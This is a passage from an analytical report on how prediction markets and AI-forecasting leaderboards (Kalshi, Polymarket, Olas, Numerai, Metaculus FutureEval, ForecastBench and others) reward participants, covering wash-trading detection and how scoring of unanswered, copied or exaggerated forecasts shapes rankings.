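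A second program pays people a coverage reward for standing offers to trade, even if nobody accepts them. Kalshi records the offers once a second, at a random moment, and gives more credit to larger offers and those closer to a reference price. Someone who offers to buy at 59 cents and sell at 61 is in effect maintaining a forecast of about 60%, and loses money to better-informed traders if they don't update it. The random timing makes it hard to post offers only at the moments that count. But a trading agent can also earn the reward by copying the crowd and placing its offers around everyone else's.

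Polymarket's US exchange rewards traders when other people accept their standing offers. Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* describes a weekly pool for sports contracts, which rose from $25,000 to the maximum of $250,000 in December 2025. Volume with any one counterparty counts only up to a tenth of a participant's total qualifying volume. Two accounts that traded only with each other would therefore get credit for a tenth of their volume, and a colluding trader would need at least ten partners to get full credit.

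### Fake volume on Polymarket

Wash trading is buying and selling without really changing one's position, often between accounts with the same owner. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a Columbia University study first released in November 2025, looked for it on Polymarket's international exchange. At the time, that exchange charged no trading fees and did not verify users' identities.

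Many Polymarket users expected the platform to issue a cryptocurrency token, though it had not promised to pay for every trade. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would distribute a token. New crypto projects often give tokens to early users according to their past activity, so traders had a reason to inflate their volume in advance. Sirolly and colleagues consider this a likely motive, but trading records alone can't establish why someone traded.

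Their method relies on two habits of wash traders, who nearly always close their positions and trade mostly with others who do the same:

1. Each wallet (a blockchain account) gets a starting score between 0 and 1, equal to the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position.
2. The algorithm replaces each score with the average of the wallet's starting score and its trading partners' current scores, weighting partners by volume. It repeats this until the scores settle.
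3. For each market, the algorithm looks for a cutoff that separates high-scoring wallets from everyone else with as little trade as possible between the two groups. It flags trades between two wallets above the cutoff.

Suppose a genuine dealer always closes its positions, while its customers hold their shares until the outcome. The dealer trades only with these customers, and they trade only with the dealer. The dealer's score starts at 1 and settles at 0.67, and the customers' scores start at 0 and settle at 0.33. Both results are below 0.8, the lowest cutoff the researchers allow. Two wash traders who start at 1 and trade only with each other stay at 1.

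This method classifies about a quarter of the 29 billion shares traded up to October 2025 as likely wash trades. The weekly proportion peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. For the whole period, a fixed cutoff of 0.99 gives an estimate of 18%, and a cutoff of 0.9 gives 29%. Fewer than 10% of markets had any suspected wash trading, but it made up 45% of all shares traded in sports markets.

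In a market on the size of a Republican win in Pennsylvania, two wallets passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. They always traded at 98.3 cents, so they created a lot of volume without changing the price. Sirolly and colleagues also identified larger clusters of wallets that traded almost entirely among themselves.

| Cluster | Wallets | Shares traded | Dollars traded | Combined profit or loss |
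|---|---|---|---|---|
| "MAY" | 200 | 116.5 million | $113.1 million | −$58 |
| "Fantasy" | 514 | 109.2 million | $109.1 million | +$1,347 |
| "TenChar" | 43,011 | 188.0 million | $1.0 million | −$9,873 |
| "Lander" | 109,142 | 932.7 million | $79.9 million | −$64,160 |

These clusters usually lost money, mostly because outsiders occasionally intercepted their orders, but the losses were tiny compared with the volume. A reward of one hundredth of a cent per share would have more than covered the Lander cluster's loss. Kalshi's maximum reward is fifty times that, so its program depends heavily on identity checks, fees and monitoring to prevent the same behaviour.

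*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) used a narrower test and found much less wash trading. It looked only for wallets trading with themselves or immediately reversing a trade, and reported a median wash share of 0.97% across 600 Polymarket markets. This is a lower bound, since the test misses schemes involving many wallets. The two results also conflict less than they appear to, because a median describes the typical market, while the Columbia estimate covers total volume, which a few heavily manipulated markets can dominate.

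The problem continued into 2026. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) summarizes a Wired investigation that reported $284 million in questionable trades linked to an election in Ethiopia. Trades made after an election can't improve the forecast of its result. Polymarket told Wired it had flagged the activity immediately and blocked the accounts, but did not explain why the trading had gone on for months.

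### Whether the prices got worse

Yash Kanoria, one of the Columbia researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". It doesn't necessarily make prices wrong either, because passing shares back and forth at the current price leaves the probability unchanged.

Wash trades can still distort the latest price in a market with few traders. In a market on whether Chop Robinson would win an American football award, after only two earlier trades, linked wallets traded at prices implying probabilities of 5.1%, then 1.6%, then 5.6% within 14 minutes. The swings probably reflect a wide gap between offers to buy and offers to sell, but anyone relying on the latest trade would have seen the probability fall by two thirds and recover for no reason.

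Fake volume may also mislead people about how much to trust a price, because they may take high volume as a sign that many people agree with it. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by their volume over the past 24 hours by default, so wash trades can attract attention to a market.

The best available figures suggest that Polymarket's prices remained well calibrated overall. Qin and Yang compared prices with payouts for about 238 million trades in resolved markets. Shares priced between 80 and 90 cents paid out about 1 cent more than they cost on average, the largest gap in any tenth of the price range. Weighting the gaps by the number of trades gives an expected calibration error of about 0.35 percentage points.

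But this calculation counts every trade, so a busy market counts far more than a quiet one, and errors in different markets can cancel out. Wash trades may even improve the result, because many of them involved shares in hopeless candidates at a fraction of a cent, and each repeated trade adds another accurate price to the average.

A direct test would compare prices in similar markets with and without wash trading, the same length of time before the outcome. No published study appears to have done this. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) excludes buyers who dealt mostly with a handful of other wallets, to keep possible wash trades from influencing its results. That is sensible for studying genuine traders, but it doesn't measure the effect of wash trading.

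*Crypto Wash Trading*, by Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), estimated that over 70% of the reported volume on unregulated crypto exchanges was fake, and found that the fake trading temporarily distorted prices. Prediction markets may be more resistant to this distortion because every share eventually pays either $1 or nothing, so traders who know the right price can profit by waiting for the payout. A cryptocurrency has no final payout to correct its price.

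Comparisons between exchanges leave it unclear whether more genuine volume improves prices. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses a study by Clinton and Huang of over 2,500 markets from the 2024 US election cycle. PredictIt had the lowest volume and strict limits on bets, but it was the most accurate, measured by the share of markets that predicted the outcome better than chance. Kalshi's share was 78% and Polymarket's was 67%. These shares reveal little about calibration, and the exchanges may have listed different questions.

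*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) used Brier scores for the same election and found that Kalshi and Polymarket both beat every poll-based model in the national presidential race. It also reports that some political markets were less accurate because low volume gave traders too little incentive. The second finding supports subsidizing low-volume markets, but not necessarily busy ones.

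Large trades aren't reliably better informed. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices in political markets tend to be too close to 50%, and that on Kalshi this bias was stronger for large trades. The effect of trade size on Polymarket was smaller and less certain. A reward proportional to volume pays the most for large trades, so it doesn't automatically favour the most accurate ones.

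Exchanges can discourage fake volume by charging fees, but fees also affect honest traders. When Polymarket introduced fees between January and March 2026, Qin and Yang's measure of wash trading fell by about 0.04 percentage points, though they had not checked the measure against confirmed cases. The estimated cost of trading rose by 0.8 cents a share, which gives informed traders less reason to correct small pricing errors.

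### How Olas pays its agents

The clearest case of automated forecasters paid for activity is Olas, whose agents trade on prediction markets for their operators. Moscatiello and colleagues describe a scheme that works as follows:

1. The operator registers an agent on a blockchain and deposits Olas' own token, OLAS. The operator can lose part of the deposit for breaking the rules.
2. The operator places the registration under the control of a staking contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the reward money.
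3. The agent bets on open markets, using probability estimates that it buys from a research service. At regular intervals, the contract checks the agent's count of these requests, as described earlier. The agent itself can trigger this check.
4. If the agent has made enough requests, it earns OLAS. If the contract runs out of money, rewards stop until someone adds more.

OLAS holders vote on how to divide newly created tokens among the staking programs. They can therefore withdraw support from a program whose agents forecast badly, but the contract doesn't do so automatically.

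One stated goal of the scheme is "intelligent predictions", which Olas tries to encourage by getting agents to consult language models. But the reward, like any flat payment, gives agents no incentive to report honest probabilities. Moscatiello and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that an agent ran a particular model or obtained data from a particular website. Such proofs would make the work harder to fake but would not show that the forecast was good.

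The activity check is a threshold, so requests beyond it earn nothing. The reward also doesn't depend on bet size. An operator who doubts an agent's forecasts can therefore meet the requirement with small bets, which limits the operator's losses and the effect on prices.

### Returns with and without the subsidy

Olas' *Data verification* page defines two returns on investment. The partial return includes only profits and losses from prediction markets, and the final return adds the staking rewards, converted to dollars. Both subtract costs such as bets, transaction fees and payments to research services.

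Suppose an agent bets $2,000, spends $100 on fees and research, and receives $1,800 in winnings. Its partial return, which excludes staking rewards, is a loss of $300, or −14% of what it spent. If it also earns $500 in staking rewards, its final return is a gain of $200, or about +10%. That gain gives the operator a good reason to keep running the agent even though its forecasts lose money, so the partial return is the better guide to forecasting skill.

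In a case study from November 2024, Olas reported 79% prediction accuracy on markets on the Gnosis Chain blockchain, more than 300 active agents a day, and over 340,000 transactions a month. By April 2026, Olas had also launched agents on Polymarket, where they had made nearly 14,700 trades in 1,750 markets.

The 79% figure is a hit rate, so it can't show whether the agents' probabilities were calibrated or whether the agents made money. If they paid an average of 60 cents a share, winning 79% of equal-sized purchases would earn about 32% before costs, but at an average of 85 cents it would lose about 7%. If 79% of the markets resolved No, an agent could also reach 79% by betting on No every time.

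Olas now calculates its success rate from the latest 10,000 bets in closed markets, but several bets often concern the same question. The Polymarket agents averaged about eight trades per market. At that rate, 10,000 bets would cover only about 1,200 questions, and chance would affect the success rate much more than if each bet concerned a separate question.

The *Traders monitoring dashboard* from Valory, a company that develops Olas software, tracks a more useful measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between market prices and outcomes. For a resolved market, this is the log score with the sign reversed, so a price that gave the actual outcome a 90% chance scores about 0.105. Honest probabilities get the best expected score on this measure, but it covers the market as a whole, so an individual agent's forecasts could be much better or worse.

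There seems to be no independent evidence on the agents' calibration. Olas publishes the database queries behind its figures, and the trades are on public blockchains, so outsiders can check much of its record. To measure calibration, they would also need the probability each agent relied on, because a bet shows only which side the agent chose and how much it staked. With those probabilities, a researcher could compare the forecasts requested by agents still short of the threshold with those requested on similar questions by agents that had already met it. Worse forecasts before the threshold would suggest that the reward was encouraging careless ones.

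### Olas' case for subsidizing activity

*The Prediction Agent Economy*, an undated post by an Olas co-founder writing as Oak, defends the rewards as a way to keep agents participating and improving, "particularly before the agents have matured to be reliably profitable". Oak acknowledges the system is not yet perfectly accurate. Agents can learn from experience which research services give the best predictions, and developers can improve how the agents bet, but an agent that shuts down after its first losses produces no further data.

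Olas also argues that people lose interest in prediction markets too quickly. In its 2024 case study, Olas reports that on platforms like Polymarket, only 49% of users remain active after a month and fewer than 1% after three months. A program can keep trading on questions too obscure to interest many people. Even a mediocre agent may provide a useful price in a market that would otherwise have no traders.

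The subsidy leaves the incentive to improve largely intact, because a better agent earns trading profits on top of the same staking reward. But it weakens selection against agents that forecast badly, since they can continue indefinitely as long as the reward exceeds their losses. Without the subsidy, they would eventually run out of money or lose their operators. Moscatiello and colleagues expect successful programs to become self-supporting, which would end this protection for weak agents.

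More agents also don't necessarily bring more information. Oak writes that 90% of the trading agents predicting Yes is a strong signal that the event will happen. But these agents buy their forecasts from research services, and if ten use the same service, they may all repeat the same mistake. The price may then look like a consensus when it reflects a single forecast.

Some sponsors may want the activity itself. Moscatiello and colleagues suggest that blockchains could use programs that pay for activity to attract agents as daily active users. A request count measures success fairly well for a sponsor with that goal, but a sponsor who wants good probabilities needs a different measure.

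### Numerai pays by score

Numerai, a hedge fund that collects stock-market predictions from outside data scientists, pays participants according to their results. Participants can stake the fund's token, NMR, on their models' predictions. Once the stocks' returns are known, Numerai adds to the stake if the model's score is positive and destroys part of it if the score is negative.

Suppose an operator stakes tokens worth $1,000 on a model with no skill. On Numerai, where the model's score is equally likely to add or remove 2% of the stake, the operator expects to gain nothing, however many rounds they enter. Under Olas' activity check, the same operator would earn the full staking reward if their agent made enough requests. Numerai's approach discourages people from entering weak models just to collect a reward, but it offers a promising beginner no income while their model improves.

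Numerai has also scored models on how much they add to its combined forecast, which reduces the benefit of copying. Its results can't show how paying by score affects calibration, because participants rank stocks by expected performance instead of giving probabilities for events. Stock returns are also very noisy, so luck can shrink a good model's stake for several rounds or increase a poor model's stake.

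## How leaderboards for AI forecasters treat unanswered questions

Numerai and Olas pay operators, but many developers of AI forecasters compete mainly for a place on a public leaderboard. They tune their systems to the leaderboard's scoring rules, including how it treats unanswered questions.

Metaculus tests AI forecasters through its FutureEval programme. Three times a year it holds a tournament in which developers' bots compete for $50,000. It also runs language models itself, all with the same simple prompt, and ranks them. Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, a tournament mainly for people, but they can't win its prizes. Two newer benchmarks use prediction markets. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) has agents estimate the probabilities of events on Polymarket, and *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives language models money to trade with.

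| Ranking | What an entrant answers | What a blank earns | How scores combine | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval bot tournament | 300–500 questions a season, one forecast each | 0, the score of an average bot | Sum | Not in the ranking |
| FutureEval model leaderboard | Most open Metaculus questions | Nothing, since models are compared on questions both answered | Skill score from head-to-head comparisons | Not in the ranking |
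| Metaculus Cup | About 50 questions, with updates | 0 for any period without a forecast | Sum of time-averaged scores | Not in the ranking |
| Foresight Arena | Every market in a round of about seven | Single blanks are impossible, but an agent can skip a round | Average | The paper separates it from resolution |
| Prediction Arena | Whatever the model chooses to trade | No gain and no loss | Account value | Win rate only |

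### Why a leaderboard wants many answers

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many answers it takes to show that an agent is better than the market. Their Alpha score is the market's squared error minus the agent's. Suppose the market price implies 60% and the agent forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. If it doesn't, the agent scores 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. If the true probability is 80%, the agent gains 0.04 on average, but the standard deviation on a single question is 0.16, four times as large.

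In general, if q is the true probability, b the market's and p the agent's, the variance of the score on one question is

4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

The number of questions needed to detect a true average edge of α is then about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)² / α²

The two constants set a 5% risk of crediting an agent that has no edge and an 80% chance of detecting a real edge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that events have a 50% chance of happening and that the agent typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, which reduces the formula to 0.139/α².

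| True edge in squared error | Questions needed | Rounds of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 | 8 |
| 0.02 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |

The formula also works for comparing two agents if the second agent's probability replaces the market's. It assumes that the questions are independent, so seven markets on one election would count as fewer than seven questions.

The figures for small edges are probably too high for a well-calibrated agent. They are based on an agent that differs from the market by 15 points even when its edge is tiny, which is far more than it should. An agent that knows the true probability and differs from the market by d has an expected edge of d², so an edge of 0.01 corresponds to a difference of 10 points. This smaller difference produces less noise, so about 620 questions are enough.

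A leaderboard with many entrants needs more answers than the table suggests, because each added entrant raises the chance that an agent with no edge passes the test by luck. With 20 such agents and a 5% false positive rate, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, and FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots.

Even 350 answers may be too few to tell the top forecasters apart. In a simulation of 50 rounds, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave three artificial agents some knowledge of the true probabilities. All three beat the simulated market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the margins was statistically significant. An agent that answered at random was easy to identify.

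### High averages on few questions

The FutureEval bot tournament uses a "spot" version of the Peer score, which counts only the forecast standing at one set time, so a bot gains nothing by updating afterwards. Developers can join at any time and start in the middle of the table with 0 points. Metaculus uses donated credits to help cover their model and search costs, so answering another question costs them little.

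On Metaculus's bot leaderboard, an unanswered question earns 0, the same as an average forecast, so a bot can expect to gain by answering only if it expects to do better than average. That average depends on which bots take part. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots in spring 2026, and if weak bots join, scoring above 0 becomes easier.

The top five bots that season, out of 297 scored questions, were:

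| Rank | Bot | Questions answered | Average score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GreeneiBot2 | 288 | 18.9 | 5,442 |
| 2 | Preseen-Atlas | 290 | 18.3 | 5,293 |
| 3 | SynapseSeer | 296 | 16.9 | 4,993 |
| 4 | manticAI | 293 | 16.0 | 4,690 |
| 5 | Preseen-Chestnut | 228 | 18.3 | 4,162 |

Preseen-Chestnut had a better average score than the bots in third and fourth place but answered at least 65 fewer questions than either. If it had done equally well on the 69 questions it left unanswered, its total score would have been about 5,420, enough for second place. Metaculus normally divides prize money in proportion to squared total scores, and under that rule its claim on the prize money would have been about 70% larger.

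Unanswered questions lowered two other bots' ranks much more. According to Metaculus, winstonBot and futuresearch had average scores that would have put them in the top five, but they finished 21st and 41st because they answered only 137 and 51 questions.

Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores because a bot can get a high average by being lucky on a few questions. Judging by the confidence intervals published for the spring results, the leading bots' scores varied from question to question with a standard deviation of roughly 40 points. The margin of error on an average is about 11 points either way after 51 questions, but less than 5 after 297. A bot that averaged 18 over 51 questions could easily have a true average of 10.

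These results can't show whether ranking bots by summed scores makes them less accurate. Within the top ten, the bots that answered fewer questions did not have lower average scores. But a bot that skips many questions can reach the top ten only if its average is high, so the comparison leaves out mediocre bots that skipped many. A better test would enter the same bots in two tournaments with similar questions, one ranked by the sum and one by the average.

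### Professionals against bots

Metaculus also compares the best bots with ten professional forecasters. It chooses the ten bots that did best on questions the professionals did not answer, then compares the two teams' combined forecasts on questions both teams answered. For yes-or-no questions, the combined forecast is the median. If one member misses a question, the team's forecast uses the other members' answers, so a blank hurts a team much less than it hurts a bot competing alone.

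The gap has narrowed sharply. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, which on a yes-or-no question is like giving the actual outcome 50% instead of 61%. In spring 2026 they trailed by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of only 0.26 points for the following season, from May to August. That gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935), but about 100 questions are too few to rule out a real difference of a few points in either direction.

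Coverage affects the individual rankings more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot when Metaculus ranked them by total score on the shared questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut finished 15th, having answered only 71 of the 99 questions, but its average of 23.2 points per question would have placed it ahead of six of the professionals. The confidence interval for that average runs from 11 to 35, so the bot may not have been better than any of them. Still, the claim that professionals individually beat nearly all bots depends partly on treating a bot's unanswered questions as average forecasts.

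In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of the ten best summer bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, but a team of all 274 trailed by 12.08. In the spring data, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but performance declined as more were added, levelling off at around 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the additional bots. Random samples of people on Metaculus, by contrast, became more accurate up to about 100 forecasters. A leaderboard that attracts hundreds of entrants can still help a sponsor find the ten bots worth using, but averaging all the entrants ignores that information.

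### The Metaculus Cup of September 2026

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), no AI had won the seasonal Cup before. In spring, two people finished ahead of the best AI.

Unlike the bot tournament, the Cup rewards updates. Metaculus bases the forecasting prize on time-averaged scores, which favour early answers and regular revision. The winning systems could therefore have led because they made better forecasts, answered more questions, started earlier or updated more often.

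The published totals don't show which explanation is right. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the standings on 20 August, shortly before the end. A bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588 and the bots cassi and manticAI with 557 and 533. The leading total could come from an average of 16.5 points on 40 questions or 22 points on 30. At either rate, two or three more questions would account for the 40-point lead over second place. Separating the explanations would require each entrant's average score, number of questions answered and share of the open time covered.

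Earlier Cups suggest that high coverage is nearly required for a high rank. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus' simple bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people in spring 2026. The bot also ranked 33rd against the 54 people who forecast more than 75% of the questions, so everyone who finished ahead of it was in that group. The same was true in the previous two Cups, where a Metaculus bot ranked 23rd of 539 overall and 23rd of 42 in the high-coverage group, then 37th of 551 and 37th of 51.

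So the bot was in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those who took part fully. Some of the people it beat had probably made a few good forecasts and left. We can't tell from this how the September winners succeeded, since their closest human rivals probably had high coverage too.

Programs can keep up with more questions than people can. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, writes that its agent read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. A person with a job can't do that much research for every question, so a scoring rule that rewards coverage and frequent updates favours programs even if their judgement is no better. That advantage is useful to a sponsor who needs current forecasts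 on many questions.

Luck could also explain the order at the top. Scott Alexander stresses the role of luck in a contest of about fifty questions in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If scores varied as much as they did in the bot tournament, chance would typically move a fifty-question total by about 280 points, seven times the August gap between first and second place. De Neufville similarly compares recent Cup results to exhibition matches.

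### When staying out wins

Foresight Arena requires each agent to submit one list of probabilities covering every market in a round, so agents can't choose which questions to answer. Each agent submits its list in encrypted form and reveals it after the deadline. Agents can't copy each other because nobody can read the forecasts until all of them are final.

An agent can still skip an entire round. The formula for the running average requires a score in every round, so the ranking depends on how the organizers fill in missing scores. This matters more under the two-step procedure because, if unrevealed forecasts dropped out of the average, an agent could submit a list and then decline to reveal it when news suggested the forecasts were wrong.

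An agent that copies the market price gets exactly zero for Alpha but a respectable Brier score on the leaderboard. In the simulation, copying the market would have placed fourth among the seven entrants by Brier score. Alpha removes most of the benefit of filling in answers without research, though an agent whose average Alpha is negative can still raise it by copying.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov choose questions partly by their trading volume over the previous 24 hours, to get reliable prices. Wash trading on Polymarket could therefore affect which questions the agents must answer.

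Prediction Arena gives each model $10,000 and a chance to trade every 15 to 45 minutes. It ranks models by the value of their accounts, so a model that never trades keeps its $10,000. From January to March 2026, six models traded real money on Kalshi and each lost between 16.0% and 30.8%, so a model that made no trades would have ranked first.

In a later three-day trial with simulated money, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades on Kalshi, so its balance didn't change. On Polymarket, where it could search for markets instead of choosing from a fixed list, it gained 6% by trading. Three days is too short to tell whether the gain came from skill.

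Zhang and colleagues defend profit as a measure because a model makes money only when its forecast differs from the crowd's and is right. An investor would also want a model that doesn't trade when it has no useful information. But a model that doesn't trade gives evaluators no evidence about its forecasts, and one that does may lose money through bad timing or oversized bets even if its probabilities are good. Prediction Arena records the share of profitable trades, but that share, like Olas' hit rate, can't show whether a model is well calibrated.

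Zhang and colleagues also found no correlation between how much research a model did and its results, though six models are too few to rule out a substantial correlation.

### Comparing forecasters on different questions

Leaderboards have to keep changing their questions. According to *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced the leaderboard ForecastBench, a fixed set becomes obsolete as newer models train on later data. The paper also warns that estimates of when a model's knowledge ends can be wrong, so the answers to old questions may be in its training data. But when the questions change, models released at different times are tested on different ones, even if they answer every question they are given.

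Suppose forecasters X and Y each answer 100 questions. Some are close calls, where half the events happen, and the rest are long shots, where 5% do.

| | Brier score on close calls | Brier score on long shots | Close calls answered | Overall Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.200 | 0.040 | 80 | 0.168 |
| Y | 0.230 | 0.045 | 20 | 0.082 |

X is better on both kinds of question, yet Y's overall score looks twice as good. Most of this difference comes from the questions' base rates. By Paleka and colleagues' formula, a forecaster that always gave the base rate would score 0.25 on the close calls but 0.0475 on the long shots.

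A change in base rates can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters who answer the same questions. Suppose one bot always says 20% and another always says 40%. If 20% of events happen, the first bot wins with a Brier score of 0.16 against 0.20 (lower is better), but if half of them happen, the second wins with 0.26 against 0.34. Neither bot separates likely events from unlikely ones, so a leaderboard covering an unusually quiet or eventful season may favor forecasters whose usual probabilities happen to be close to that season's base rate.

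Subtracting the base-rate score restores the right order in the table. X beats the base-rate score by 0.0415 and Y beats it by 0.006. But the margin still depends on the mixture of questions, because close calls leave more room to beat the base-rate score. With X's mixture, Y's margin would have been 0.0165, nearly three times as large, without Y forecasting any better.

The FutureEval model leaderboard deals with different question sets by comparing models in pairs. Metaculus calculates the difference between two models' log scores and combines these comparisons into a skill score for each model, with OpenAI's GPT-4o set at zero. It counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast, because models tend to get worse as their training data ages. Since Metaculus runs the models itself, developers can't raise a model's score by choosing which questions it answers.

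ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard draws some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, such as economic statistics. It converts the adjusted Brier scores to an index on which a perfect forecaster gets 100% and an uninformed guess gets 50%. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on the difficulty adjustment to put their questions and the models' newer ones on the same scale.

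*The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that a forecaster's published index can change even when their adjusted score stays the same. The superforecasters' adjusted score had not changed since July 2024, but their index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the reference value used to convert scores into the index had risen by 37%. Someone comparing an old index with a new one could mistake the drop for a decline in skill.

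*The copier line* also compares 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they were shown. Of these, 442 did worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. On questions like these, filling blanks with the market price would therefore improve most entrants' scores, and the easiest way for them to climb the leaderboard would be to answer fewer questions.

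## Reward rules for automated forecasters compared

A sponsor who writes the rules for a contest decides which kind of agent will win it. Take an invented contest of 200 yes-or-no questions with many entrants, in which each forecast earns points relative to the other forecasts on the same question, so an average forecast earns 0. Four of the entrants are:

- A, a specialist that answers 40 questions and averages +10
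- B, a generalist that answers all 200 and averages +3
- C, which copies the crowd forecast on all 200 and averages +1
- D, which answers five questions and averages +30 by luck

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 40 | 200 | 200 | 5 |
| Mean | 10 | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Mean, with short records padded with zeros to 40 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Sum | 400 | 600 | 200 | 150 |
| Share of the four agents' prize money, by squared sum | 27% | 62% | 7% | 4% |
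| Sum, minus what copying would earn | 360 | 400 | 0 | 145 |

B and C tie if the sponsor counts answers, D wins on the plain mean, and A wins on the padded mean. B wins under the other three rules, but its lead over A shrinks from 200 points to 40 when the sponsor subtracts the one point per question that an agent can earn by copying.

Agents like D are common. If scores vary as much as in Metaculus's bot tournament, with a standard deviation of about 40 points per question, an agent with no skill has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of averaging +30 or more over five questions. Padding moves D below A but not below B. In a single contest, chance would also affect the other agents' averages, which are treated here as real skill.

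### What the buyer needs

An insurer pricing 200 risks needs a forecast for every question. It does best by using A's forecasts on A's 40 questions and B's on the other 160, which gives 880 points if B is equally good on both sets. If the insurer already has the crowd forecast for free, the two agents together improve on it by 680 points. If B is added first, it contributes 400 points and A then contributes 280. If A is added first, it contributes 360 and B then contributes 320. The two agents are therefore worth about the same to the insurer, although the squared sum pays B more than twice as much.

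For an investor with 20 critical decisions, the sponsor could give the 20 questions about them ten times the weight of the rest. If A answered all 20 of those questions and 20 others, its weighted total would be 2,200, against 1,140 for B. If A answered 40 questions but none of those 20, its total would be 400 and B would win. The weights therefore help A only if it specializes in the questions the investor needs answered.

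Weighting discourages agents from spending effort on easy questions that nobody will use. But it also gives them a reason to neglect the 180 questions with lower weights, and it increases the effect of luck on scores. With these weights, the 200 questions measure skill only about as reliably as 66 equally weighted ones. As with coverage, the sponsor has to fix the weights before the outcomes are known.

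Metaculus gives lower weights to closely related questions. Weighting questions by a buyer's needs would use the same arithmetic, though nobody seems to have published a test of how agents respond.

### Coverage and blanks

A sponsor can make coverage a condition of entry. *The copier line* reports that ForecastBench lists a model only if it has answered at least 95% of the questions. In the invented contest, this rule would require 190 answers and exclude both A and D. Excluding D prevents a short, lucky record from winning, but excluding A deprives the sponsor of its best forecasts. A could qualify by copying the crowd on 150 more questions. This would take a program almost no work and would raise A's total to 550, but it would give the sponsor no new information.

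A coverage bonus keeps specialists in the contest but rewards copying even more directly. A bonus of 2 points per answer would give C 600 points and A 480, and any bonus above 1.25 points puts the copier ahead of the specialist. The bonus makes more sense on questions that have no crowd forecast to copy.

The sponsor must also decide how to score unanswered questions. ForecastBench fills them in with a 50% forecast, which is a severe penalty on its prediction-market questions. On these, the market price has an average squared error of about 0.077, while a 50% forecast has an error of 0.25. An unanswered question therefore scores about 0.173 worse than the market price on average, which is ten times the superforecasters' average advantage over the market. This discourages agents from skipping questions but gives those with no view of their own a strong reason to submit the market price.

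Filling blanks with the crowd forecast removes that reason. If each blank in the invented contest earned 1 point, the same as a copied forecast, the totals would be 600 for B, 560 for A, 345 for D and 200 for C. Subtracting the value of copying leaves the same gaps between the agents, so the two rules produce the same ranking.

If organizers fill in skipped questions with a crowd forecast, they should use one that the agents could have seen. ForecastBench shows entrants a market price that is ten days old when their forecasts are due. On questions where both prices are known, the old price has an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.077 for the price on the due date. If organizers filled in skipped questions with the newer price, an agent could do better by skipping a question than by copying the price it was shown.

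### Showing what copying would earn

*The copier line* proposes marking on the ForecastBench leaderboard the score an agent would get by submitting the prices it was shown. In August 2026, that score would have been 70.93 on the leaderboard's market index, and 204 of the 273 listed entries scored no higher.

ForecastBench also ran its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Providing the price raised a typical run's score by about 16 points. The models averaged around 68 with the price, which was still worse than submitting the price itself as the forecast. A reader who saw only the 68 might credit the models with accuracy that came from the market price.

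Subtracting the copier's score prevents this mistake, but it can favour some questions over others. When a question is harder for the market, the average forecaster's squared error rises by only about two thirds as much as the market's. Agents that can choose their questions may therefore look better against the market by picking mostly those priced near 50%. Subtraction also undervalues C for a buyer who has no access to the crowd forecast, because C gives that buyer 200 slightly better-than-average answers.

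Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version of Foresight Arena might score only the markets where an agent meaningfully disagrees with the market price. This would stop forecasts that nearly copy the price from diluting the results, but a fixed threshold would reward exaggeration. If the market price is 60%, the agent believes 68% and the threshold is 10 points, an honest forecast doesn't count. A forecast of 70% does count, and the agent expects its squared error to be 0.08² − 0.02² = 0.006 lower than the market's. If the sponsor adds up these scores, any agent whose belief is more than halfway to the threshold can expect to gain by exaggerating.

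### Charging for answers or computation

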